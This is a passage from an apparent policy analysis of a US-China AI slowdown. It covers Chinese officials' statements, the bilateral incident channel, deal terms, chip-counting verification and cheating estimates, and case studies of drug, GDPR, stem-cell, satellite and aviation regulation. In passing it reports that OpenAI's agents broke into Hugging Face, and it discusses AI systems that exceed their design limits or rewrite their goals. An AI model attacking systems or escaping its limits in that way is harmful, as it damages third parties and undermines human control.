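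Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier while obeying these rules, which is evidence against Mike Johnson's claim that China would overtake the United States if Washington regulated AI. This evidence doesn't weaken P1, because a company can keep training its next model while it waits for officials to register the last one.

### What Chinese officials and advisers say about slowing down

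In his September essay, Amodei called for a global slowdown but also urged Washington to keep China behind by not selling it powerful chips or the machines that make them, and by stopping Chinese companies from using data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials responded to the call to keep China behind. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (The Korea Times, 2026, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On the day the essay came out, a senior Chinese security official had accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

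A Fortune article, reprinted as ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), concluded from such statements that both presidents had rejected a slowdown. The evidence is much better for Trump, who had said so himself. For Xi, the article relies on Guo, who attacked the tone of the American debate but did not say what China would do if the United States slowed down. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi, at the White House later that month, called for AI development to remain "always under human control". He could support a joint limit on those grounds, but he did not commit to one by saying this.

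Chinese industry has opposed a pause since the idea first became prominent. After the 2023 open letter, Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-technology company iFlytek, said there was "no way to stop or reverse" a technology once it had advanced, according to China Daily (2023).

The clearest recent statements come from a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, run by three universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore. Amodei and Sam Altman had published new essays on the risks two days earlier. The South China Morning Post reported the debate the next day, and The Free Press Journal summarises its report. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him at greater length, objecting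 to restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

Gao did make an exception for systems that could go beyond the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals, which he would restrict. Amodei fears much the same systems, and a rule against them could catch some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in. Gao and Amodei disagree about whether to slow everyone down before such systems appear. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who chaired the session, pointed out that a company may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, which is a difficulty for Gao's approach. He also said that AI had already begun to improve itself, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

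Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as an industry where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Amodei uses the same comparison to argue for American rules, so they agree on more than the headlines suggest. But aviation rules also let regulators ground an aircraft until its maker has fixed it, even when market forces favor keeping it flying.

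These speakers advise the government but do not make its policy. The state news agency Xinhua did not mention the slowdown in its report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026). Some Chinese specialists also want priorities to change. Zhang Hongjiang, an investor and computer scientist, told Yicai Global that developers should put more effort into testing models and less into extending their capabilities (*Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, 2026). But Asia Society expects proposals based on the fear of losing control of AI to gain little support in China, and thinks joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has better prospects.

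P1 is therefore well supported if it means that China would not follow a unilateral American pause. Chinese officials treat talk of a slowdown as an attempt to hold their country back, and nobody in authority has offered to match an American pause. It is much less certain whether China would accept a joint limit. Neither government has published a proposal for one, so Chinese officials have never had to accept or refuse it in public.

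### The dialogue and the incident channel

After their September summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' versions of the announcement. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese version called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

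On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement included that understanding, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

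The dialogue seems to have stalled, or at least gone quiet. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, days before the summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

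Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

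The United States has no federal duty of this kind, only state laws such as California's. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, but that rule was not written for a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory. Companies may also be slow to realise what has happened. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

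An alert system does not slow AI development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow, according to VOA. He told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Still, a joint limit would need the same groundwork as the alert channel, because both governments would have to define a dangerous event, require companies to report it and keep technical staff who can assess the reports.

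### What a deal would have to offer China

Global coordination is the last of Amodei's three steps, though he says they need not happen strictly in order. He considers the resident evaluators from his first step the key to checking any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

His second step, coordination among democracies, makes the third harder. He wants democracies to keep as large a lead as they can while they slow down, and China would then have to join an arrangement designed to keep it behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib on the legal and national security website Lawfare, argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China's supply of chips to get a deal that binds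 both.

A deal's effect on the country in second place depends on how the deal is designed. The table assumes the 6.5-month lead and the 16-fold advantage in compute that the Institute for Progress estimated.

| Terms | What happens to the American lead | Who has most reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | Stays at about 6.5 months | China |
| Both halve their research compute | Stays about the same, because the ratio of compute does not change | China |
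| Both stop at the same level of capability | Shrinks to nothing as Chinese developers reach the level | The United States |
| Both stop at the same level until a fixed date | Shrinks, then probably grows again after the date, because American companies have more chips | Neither has an overwhelming reason |

The last design gives China a period of equality and lets the United States keep its chips as insurance. It would still need the support of American officials, who want the lead over China to be as large as possible.

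Threatening China's access to chips works by making it worse for China to continue alone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country gained 25 points by continuing while its rival paused, so the threatened loss would have to outweigh that gain. If the forecast by 80,000 Hours is right, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and losing them would set China back by roughly five months. That is a serious loss, but it might not deter a government that thinks it could win the race.

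The threat also loses force once Washington carries it out. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips and on renting them abroad, without asking for anything on AI safety in return. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. To trade chips for a slowdown, Washington must be willing to relax the controls when China complies, but Amodei and many officials want the controls for their own sake. China can make threats too. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons, and it restricted exports of them in 2025.

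### What inspectors could count

Each government would want to know whether the other was keeping its promise. Arms-control treaties have dealt with this problem by limiting things inspectors can count, and in AI hardware is the easiest thing to count.

Checking an agreement would begin with counting chips. Almost all the most advanced ones come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Sales records therefore show roughly how many chips exist and who bought them, but they miss smuggled chips and those made in China. CNAS, a national security think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

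A second check would show where the chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes five thousandths of a second or less, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip registered in Malaysia could not pass that test from Beijing if the server were near its registered location. Chips already in use would need new software for this, and their owners would have to let them answer.

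Large data centres are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment, and their heat sensors can help show whether a site is running.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind, describes one method:

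- Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
- The developer keeps a full record of every large training run.
- Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and compare them with the record.
- They repeat small parts of the training themselves, to make sure that the record is genuine.

The sample can be small. If 1% of a country's declared chips are doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The method is still a proposal, and it can't detect forbidden work at undeclared sites.

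### What they could not count

Satellites cannot detect improvements in training methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years under a compute cap, a developer could train a model that would have needed eight times the cap at the start. Negotiators would have to lower the cap regularly and guess by how much.

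Self-improvement is harder still to observe. A company that uses a model to design its successor runs that model on the same kind of chips, and often in the same buildings, as the copies that answer customers' questions, and the power consumption looks the same. Inspectors would need the company's internal logs, and people who understood them, to enforce a rule like Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps with research.

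The resident evaluators could read those logs, but neither state is likely to let the other's citizens do so. An inspector who sees how a company trains its models can take its methods home, and American companies already accuse Chinese ones of copying. Engineers from countries that both sides trust could do the work instead. Alternatively, each country could inspect its own companies and let the other check only the hardware, which would be easier to agree on but much easier to cheat.

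This makes some limits far easier to verify than others. A ban on very large training runs could be checked fairly well within a few years if both governments wanted it, but a limit on how fast AI improves itself could not be verified from outside at all.

### What cheating would gain

A violation matters only if it changes who is ahead before the other side finds out. Suppose both countries halt, and China secretly keeps 10,000 H100 chips running. The site would draw about 14 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do. Those chips would need about four years for a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, though newer chips could do it several times faster. The 140,000 smuggled chips could finish in three and a half months, but together they would need about 200 megawatts.

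Hidden chips are more useful for experiments. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimates suggest, a country that hid a tenth of its research compute could still do research at about 32% of its normal speed. It would make about four months of progress in a year-long halt. Chinese developers who started 6.5 months behind would need more than 20 months to reach the frozen American frontier. If inspectors found the site after six months, the developers would have gained about two months, and the United States would still be ahead when it resumed.

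For the leading country, then, a halt of a year or so doesn't need perfect verification. China's position is worse, because American cheating at the same rate would extend the American lead from 6.5 months to more than ten. China therefore has reason to ask for stricter checks on American companies than the United States needs in return, even though the Chinese system is more secretive. American openness would give China some help, since more than 1,200 employees signed the July letter on pacing and a secret project at an American company would have a fair chance of leaking to the press.

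These estimates are based on people doing the research. If AI systems did most of it, a hidden cluster could run thousands of them day and night, and its owner might need only a few undetected months to pull far ahead. Stealing the best model's weights would be even quicker. A halt would therefore be easier to enforce if it were signed before AI research is automated, and it would hold better if companies had secured their weights.

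### Other countries during a two-party halt

Britain, France, Canada, South Korea, Israel and the Gulf states also have AI industries, and a deal between the United States and China would not bind them. Their developers could continue training, though most would need a long time to reach the frontier, since those two countries have the largest stocks of chips. These other countries could also attract researchers who wanted to keep working, or rent data centres to American and Chinese companies trying to get round the limit. The Gulf states have the money and energy to do this on a large scale.

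The United States and China would have ways to stop other countries from continuing. The United States can refuse export licences for chips and forbid its companies to train models abroad that they may not train at home. Several other countries would probably prefer to join, because a halt at a common limit would give their companies time to close some of the gap with the leaders.

There is no obvious body for them to join. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. Xi has urged the United Nations to take the lead in regulating AI, but Trump opposes international rules. A two-party halt would probably have to begin as a bargain between the United States and China, with other states added one at a time as they asked for chips.

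## What regulation did to innovation and competitiveness in other industries

Without an agreement, the United States would regulate its AI developers while China applied different rules or none. Opponents of regulation say the country would then lose its lead. Economists have measured what strict rules did to several other industries, and their results range from a doubling of research costs to no lasting harm. Most of these economists did not measure the rules' benefits. A drug law that reduces the number of new drugs may still be worth having if it prevents enough injuries, so these studies are evidence about competitiveness but do not settle whether each rule was a good idea.

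### American drugs after 1962

In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA control over tests on people and removed the deadline by which the agency had to reject an application or let the drug go on sale. Senator Estes Kefauver had started hearings in 1959 because he thought companies were charging high prices for new drugs that were no better than old ones. The thalidomide disaster then won his bill the support it needed, although the existing law had been enough to keep that drug off the American market.

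Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, counting only chemicals not previously sold there. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments to US drug law. He assumed that companies develop drugs in response to the size of the market, which he measured by prescriptions and spending on doctors, and fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. The equation matched those years well, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. When he extended it to 1970, it predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall after 1962 to the amendments.

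Peltzman found little sign that the fall was harmless because the missing drugs were useless ones. If exaggerated claims had been selling bad drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them, but it held up. Hospitals, which often choose drugs through specialist committees, were initially slow to buy the pre-1962 drugs, yet doubled their purchases as a share of the market within four years. On his deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share of poor drugs halved, which favours the amendments, but he calculated that patients had never wasted much money on poor drugs.

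Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million because there was less price competition. They saved less than about $75 million by avoiding useless drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year. Peltzman wrote that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect, so in his view the FDA was reducing the number of drugs without selecting the better ones. In a separate study, he concluded that including unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the net loss larger.

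The main objection is that Peltzman blamed the law for everything his equation could not explain. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, listed other possible causes. Researchers might already have made the easy discoveries, thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious, and safety tests were becoming more elaborate and expensive regardless of the law. These would all have affected Britain too, but Britain, which began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963, did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. The three economists therefore used Britain to estimate what would have happened in the United States without the amendments.

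They compared the number of new drugs each country's laboratories discovered with the industry's research spending there about five years earlier. Their figures imply the following research spending per new drug, in millions of 1963 dollars.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost of a new drug rose about sixfold in the United States and nearly threefold in Britain. Much of the American increase therefore had causes other than the amendments, but after more detailed calculations, Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the amendments had still raised the cost by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. British costs then more than doubled in the early 1970s, when Britain tightened its own law, while American costs rose by about a third.

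They considered this a minimum because they treated the whole British increase as unrelated to regulation, although British companies also developed drugs for the American market and had to meet its rules. But the comparison depends on only two British years before 1962, and the American industry had peaked shortly before that. If 1960 and 1961 were unusually good years for American companies, the law did less damage than the table suggests.

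### The drug lag and faster reviews

The FDA took about seven months to review a new drug before the 1962 amendments and about 27 months by 1967. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell found that useful medicines were reaching patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, and called the delay a "drug lag". The lag was longer for heart drugs than for antibiotics, which are easier to test. In 1960–61 companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs in the United States as in Britain, but in 1966–71 they introduced only about half as many.

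Some of the industry's activity also moved abroad. After 1962, companies launched a growing share of their American-discovered drugs first, or only, in Britain. They could not export a drug from the United States until the FDA approved it, so some built factories in other countries. By the 1970s they were doing more of their research overseas. But American companies did not lose their home market to foreign ones, because a British company needed FDA approval to sell there too.

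Congress dealt with the delay in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies a fee for each application. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and promised in return to decide most applications by a deadline. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Nicholas Downing and colleagues later found that between 2001 and 2010, the FDA took a median of 303 days to finish its first review of a drug, while its European counterpart took 366. The FDA was the first to approve 64% of the drugs that both approved.

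The lag disappeared without Congress weakening the requirement that companies prove their drugs work. In 1990 drug companies spent more on research in Europe than in the United States, but within about a decade they were spending more in the United States. High American drug prices probably explain more of that change than faster reviews do, but the change still shows that a strict regulator need not drive an industry away from a large market.

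Faster reviews may have let more dangerous drugs through. The auditors found that 3.5% of the drugs approved in the first eight years of fees were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. In the same year, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that withdrawn drugs had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

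More recent evidence also suggests that the speed of approval matters a great deal. *Peltzman Revisited*, an update of the 1973 study, calculated that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". It also found that loosening the rules on selling generic drugs discouraged innovation, because new drugs then faced cheaper competition, but that consumers gained more from the lower prices than they lost from the reduced innovation.

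### French companies with 49 employees

General rules unrelated to product safety can also discourage innovation. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. An unusually large number of French companies stay just below 50 employees.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, used patents to test whether these companies also innovate less. Larger companies are usually more likely to innovate, but the share that did so fell sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. When foreign demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control, companies generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, presumably because growth would have brought them under the rules.

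"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" uses a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect of French labor rules that apply to companies with 50 or more employees. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which would lower France's growth rate from 1.7% to 1.6% a year. After 20 years, the economy would be about 2% smaller than without the rules. The rules discouraged only small improvements, because companies that crossed the threshold tried to make a major invention that would let them grow well past it.

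The 5.7% figure depends heavily on the model. Other researchers have reached conflicting results on laws that make it harder to dismiss workers. Some found that such laws increase innovation, and one comparison between countries found that they reduce major inventions but not small improvements, the opposite of the French result. Aghion and colleagues did not measure whether French innovation moved abroad. A foreign company exporting to France from factories abroad did not have to follow the French rules.

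The revenue and compute thresholds in California's and the EU's AI laws could have a similar effect, because a developer just below a threshold has a reason to stay there. Legislators could weaken that incentive by adding duties gradually, because the French companies were avoiding a sudden increase in duties.

### Investors and apps after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became law in April 2016 and became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies may collect and use personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

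*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture capital deals in Europe with deals elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 31% for companies that relied more on data and 30.3% for those less than three years old. Investment in businesses that sell to consumers began to fall after the law passed in 2016, before any company had to comply.

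Part of the problem was that investors could not tell which products would turn out to be legal. The GDPR sets out general principles, and national authorities could interpret them differently. Small companies often depended on large platforms such as Google and Facebook to show them how to comply, and many platforms announced their plans only around the day enforcement began.

The estimate has weaknesses. If an investor backed an American startup instead of a European one, the gap between the United States and Europe grew by two deals, although Europe lost only one. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, however. The study also counts deals, not inventions, and covers less than a year of enforcement. The first version, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), acknowledged funding from Data Catalyst, an organisation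 that works on data policy.

Some investment left Europe. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in the United States. Deals led by European investors fell by about 13%, but that drop was not statistically significant. American investors became more likely to join deals led by European investors, which let them rely on a partner who knew the local rules. A revised version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compared industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use less, and found a 19.2% relative fall in deals that involved American investors and no European ones.

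In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by half. It is hard to predict which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps would also mean far fewer successful ones. Their model implies that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

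That study has no comparison group unaffected by the GDPR, because the same store serves Europe and the rest of the world. Google also tightened its own rules for developers during those years, which may explain some of the departures. Janssen and colleagues did not estimate what users gained in privacy. An app developer with European users had to comply with the GDPR even if it moved to California, so the law did not favour foreign developers over European ones, but it did favour large companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers soon after enforcement began, and that Google gained market share from smaller rivals.

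### American stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for existing cell lines, though they could still create new ones with private money. American researchers had been the first to isolate these cells, in 1998, so the restriction slowed a country that was leading the field.

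Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) by counting how often scientists in different countries cited the field's most important papers. They compared this with citations in RNA interference, a method of switching off genes discovered at about the same time but not restricted by the government. American stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of that shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the gap then narrowed.

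Much of the recovery in embryonic stem cell research came from scientists at leading universities, which could raise money elsewhere, and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. California voters approved $3 billion for the field in 2004, and President Obama lifted the restriction on federal funding in 2009. Some of the work moved into partnerships abroad, but the United States remained a leader. The comparison with RNA interference depends on how similar the two fields were, and RNA interference may have grown faster for unrelated reasons.

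This is the closest of these cases to a unilateral limit on AI research, but American scientists could get around it with money from private donors and state governments, and with cell lines that were still eligible. AI developers already pay for their own research, so a legal cap on compute would leave them no comparable replacement inside the country. The cap would probably have a larger effect than the funding rule, and the loss would last as long as the cap did.

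### American satellites after 1999

Starting in March 1999, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons, to protect American technology. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite had crashed seconds after launch, and engineers from the American manufacturer helped investigate. A congressional committee concluded that such help could improve Chinese missiles, which use similar technology.

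A company now needed a State Department licence to sell a satellite abroad, and often another to discuss technical details with a foreign customer. The rules also applied to American parts in foreign products, so a European company needed American permission to launch a satellite in China if it contained a controlled American component. Foreign buyers had to allow for delays and a possible refusal. A French-led manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, designed satellites without controlled American parts and advertised this as an advantage. Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites from 2005.

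By the industry's own estimates, the American share of satellite exports fell from about three-quarters in the mid-1990s to about a quarter a decade later. That decline overstates the rules' effect, because it is measured from four years before the rules changed. The collapse of the telecommunications boom after 2000 also cut orders, and European governments were supporting their own manufacturers. Nobody has separated these causes as carefully as the drug studies did.

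US export controls on satellites led Chinese launch companies to lose most of their Western customers for years, but China went on to build its own satellites and rockets. Congress allowed the controls to be loosened in a law passed at the start of 2013. Most commercial satellites returned to the ordinary export list the following year, though sales to China remained banned.

The rules did the most damage where foreign companies could supply a substitute. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in the summer of 2026 could do similar damage, because a customer in Brazil or Indonesia who loses access to an American model can switch to a Chinese one, including an open model that Washington cannot withdraw. Advanced chips are harder to replace while China cannot make equally good ones in large numbers, but the controls on chips give Chinese companies the same reason to design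 around American parts that the Europeans had.

### Strict rules that may have helped

Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. He and Claas van der Linde developed the idea in 1995, arguing that pollution is often waste and that a well-designed rule makes a company look for savings it had overlooked. The company may also gain an early lead in products that other countries will need once they adopt similar rules. Aghion and colleagues mention this as an exception to the view that regulation discourages innovation.

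Economists have tested whether environmental regulation encourages innovation and whether the gains offset the cost of compliance. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries spent more on research after the cost of complying with pollution rules rose, but did not obtain more patents overall. Paul Lanoie and colleagues surveyed about 4,200 factories in seven countries and reported in 2011 that strict rules encouraged environmental innovation, but that the benefits did not cover the cost of complying.

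Two later studies used better comparisons. American counties with dirtier air face stricter rules, so Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared factories there with factories elsewhere. The rules lowered the productivity of polluting factories by at least 2.6%. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared European companies that had to buy permits for their carbon emissions with similar companies that did not. The regulated companies produced up to 10% more low-carbon inventions and did not cut back on other kinds. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that American multinationals subject to stricter air rules had increased their foreign output by 9%, so some production did move abroad.

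On this evidence, rules can direct research towards what they require, but the gains seldom cover the cost of complying. A law that required AI developers to show that they can control their models would probably increase research on control, but it would be unlikely to make American companies faster overall.

Aviation is the best example of safety rules increasing demand. In the early 1920s the US government did not license pilots or inspect aircraft, and many people thought flying was too dangerous. Industry leaders asked Congress for federal safety rules because they believed aviation could not succeed commercially without them. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 provided them. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and more than 170,000 in 1929.

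The rules do not account for all of that growth. The government also paid airlines generously to carry mail, aircraft were improving quickly, and Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 made flying popular. Economists have no unregulated American airline industry to use as a comparison. Even so, American manufacturers went on to lead the world under one of the strictest safety systems of any industry, and foreign manufacturers had to satisfy the same regulator before American airlines could fly their aircraft.

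### What separates the harmful rules from the harmless ones

| Rule | Measured effect | Could companies tell how and when they would comply? | Did foreign competitors face it? | What moved abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug amendments, 1962 | Research cost per new drug about doubled | The standard was fairly clear, but reviews were slow until the 1990s | Yes, to sell in the United States | First launches, and some factories and research |
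| French 50-employee rules | Innovation 5.7% lower | Yes | No, if they exported to France | Not measured |
| GDPR | EU venture deals 26% lower relative to the United States, and half as many new apps | Not at first | Yes, to serve people in the EU | Some American investment |
| Stem-cell funding limit | Research 35% to 40% below the expected level, then a recovery | Yes | No | Some work, through foreign partners |
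| Satellite export rules | American share of exports fell steeply, partly for other reasons | No, each sale needed a licence | No | Sales |
| Aviation safety | No measured harm | Mostly | Yes, to fly for American airlines | No clear sign of a move |

Whether a rule applies to foreign companies depends on what it controls. Drug approval and the GDPR control what companies may offer in a particular market, so foreign sellers must comply too. The stem-cell and satellite rules controlled what Americans could do, and foreign competitors were free to continue. In AI, a testing requirement for models sold in the United States could apply to a Chinese company as much as to OpenAI. A cap on research compute, a wait before using a new model in research, or a halt would bind only developers under American control. The race argument is therefore stronger against limits on development than against rules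 on sales.

Open weights make it hard to apply even rules on sales equally to American and foreign models. The government could forbid American cloud companies to host a Chinese model that had not passed government tests, but it could not stop people from downloading the model. If the rule covered exports, American companies would also be at a disadvantage abroad, as American satellite manufacturers were after 1999.

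Review speed matters more for AI than for drugs. A drug company with a patent can sell a successful medicine for a decade or more, so a two-year review takes away only part of its income. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and a 27-month review would last about four times as long as the estimated American lead of 6.5 months. User fees might shorten reviews, since the leading developers could easily pay for enough reviewers. Finding those reviewers would be harder, because few people outside the companies know how to test frontier models. Deadlines also carry a risk, since reviewers may approve doubtful products to meet them.

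Companies would face more uncertainty under an AI rule than drug companies face now, because nobody has agreed on what a safe model is. Experience with the GDPR suggests that investors would react before such a rule took effect, and that small companies would suffer most. A regulator could reduce the harm by publishing the tests in advance and agreeing with each developer on what evidence it would accept, as the FAA does with aircraft manufacturers. The open-ended pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would create much more uncertainty.

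The trust that safety rules brought to aviation carries over only partly to AI. Passengers feared for their own lives, so safer aircraft brought more customers. Hospitals and banks might likewise buy more AI if an independent body had tested its reliability. But a biological attack or a loss of control over an AI system would mostly harm people other than the customer, and millions of people already use AI models that no government has certified. Those risks are more like pollution, where customers have little reason to pay more for goods from a cleaner factory. A serious disaster could change that by frightening customers away.

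By rough comparison, ordinary compliance would take little from the American lead, but a deep cut in research lasting two years would erase it. If a safety rule doubled the cost of AI research, as the 1962 amendments did for drugs, the effect would be about the same as halving research compute, which would shorten the lead by 3.25 months by the Institute for Progress method. If a rule slowed progress by 5.7%, the French figure, the loss would be about three weeks a year. A two-year shortfall like the one in stem-cell research would shorten the lead by eight to ten months. These conversions are crude, since patents and citations do not measure progress in AI, and they assume that China keeps its present speed.

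## Whether rivals have held back before

Those estimates assume that China would keep going whatever the United States did. American governments have often assumed the same about a rival since 1939. Sometimes they were wrong about what the rival was doing, and sometimes they held back without being sure the rival would do the same.

### The German bomb

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that a uranium atom can split and release energy, and by the spring of 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. That August, one of them, Leo Szilard, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt.

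The American atomic bomb programme stayed small for three years. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German work. That September the government gave the project top priority and a new head, General Leslie Groves, and in the next three years it spent more than 100 times as much as in the previous three. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total at $1.83 billion, about 0.75% of a year's GDP, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

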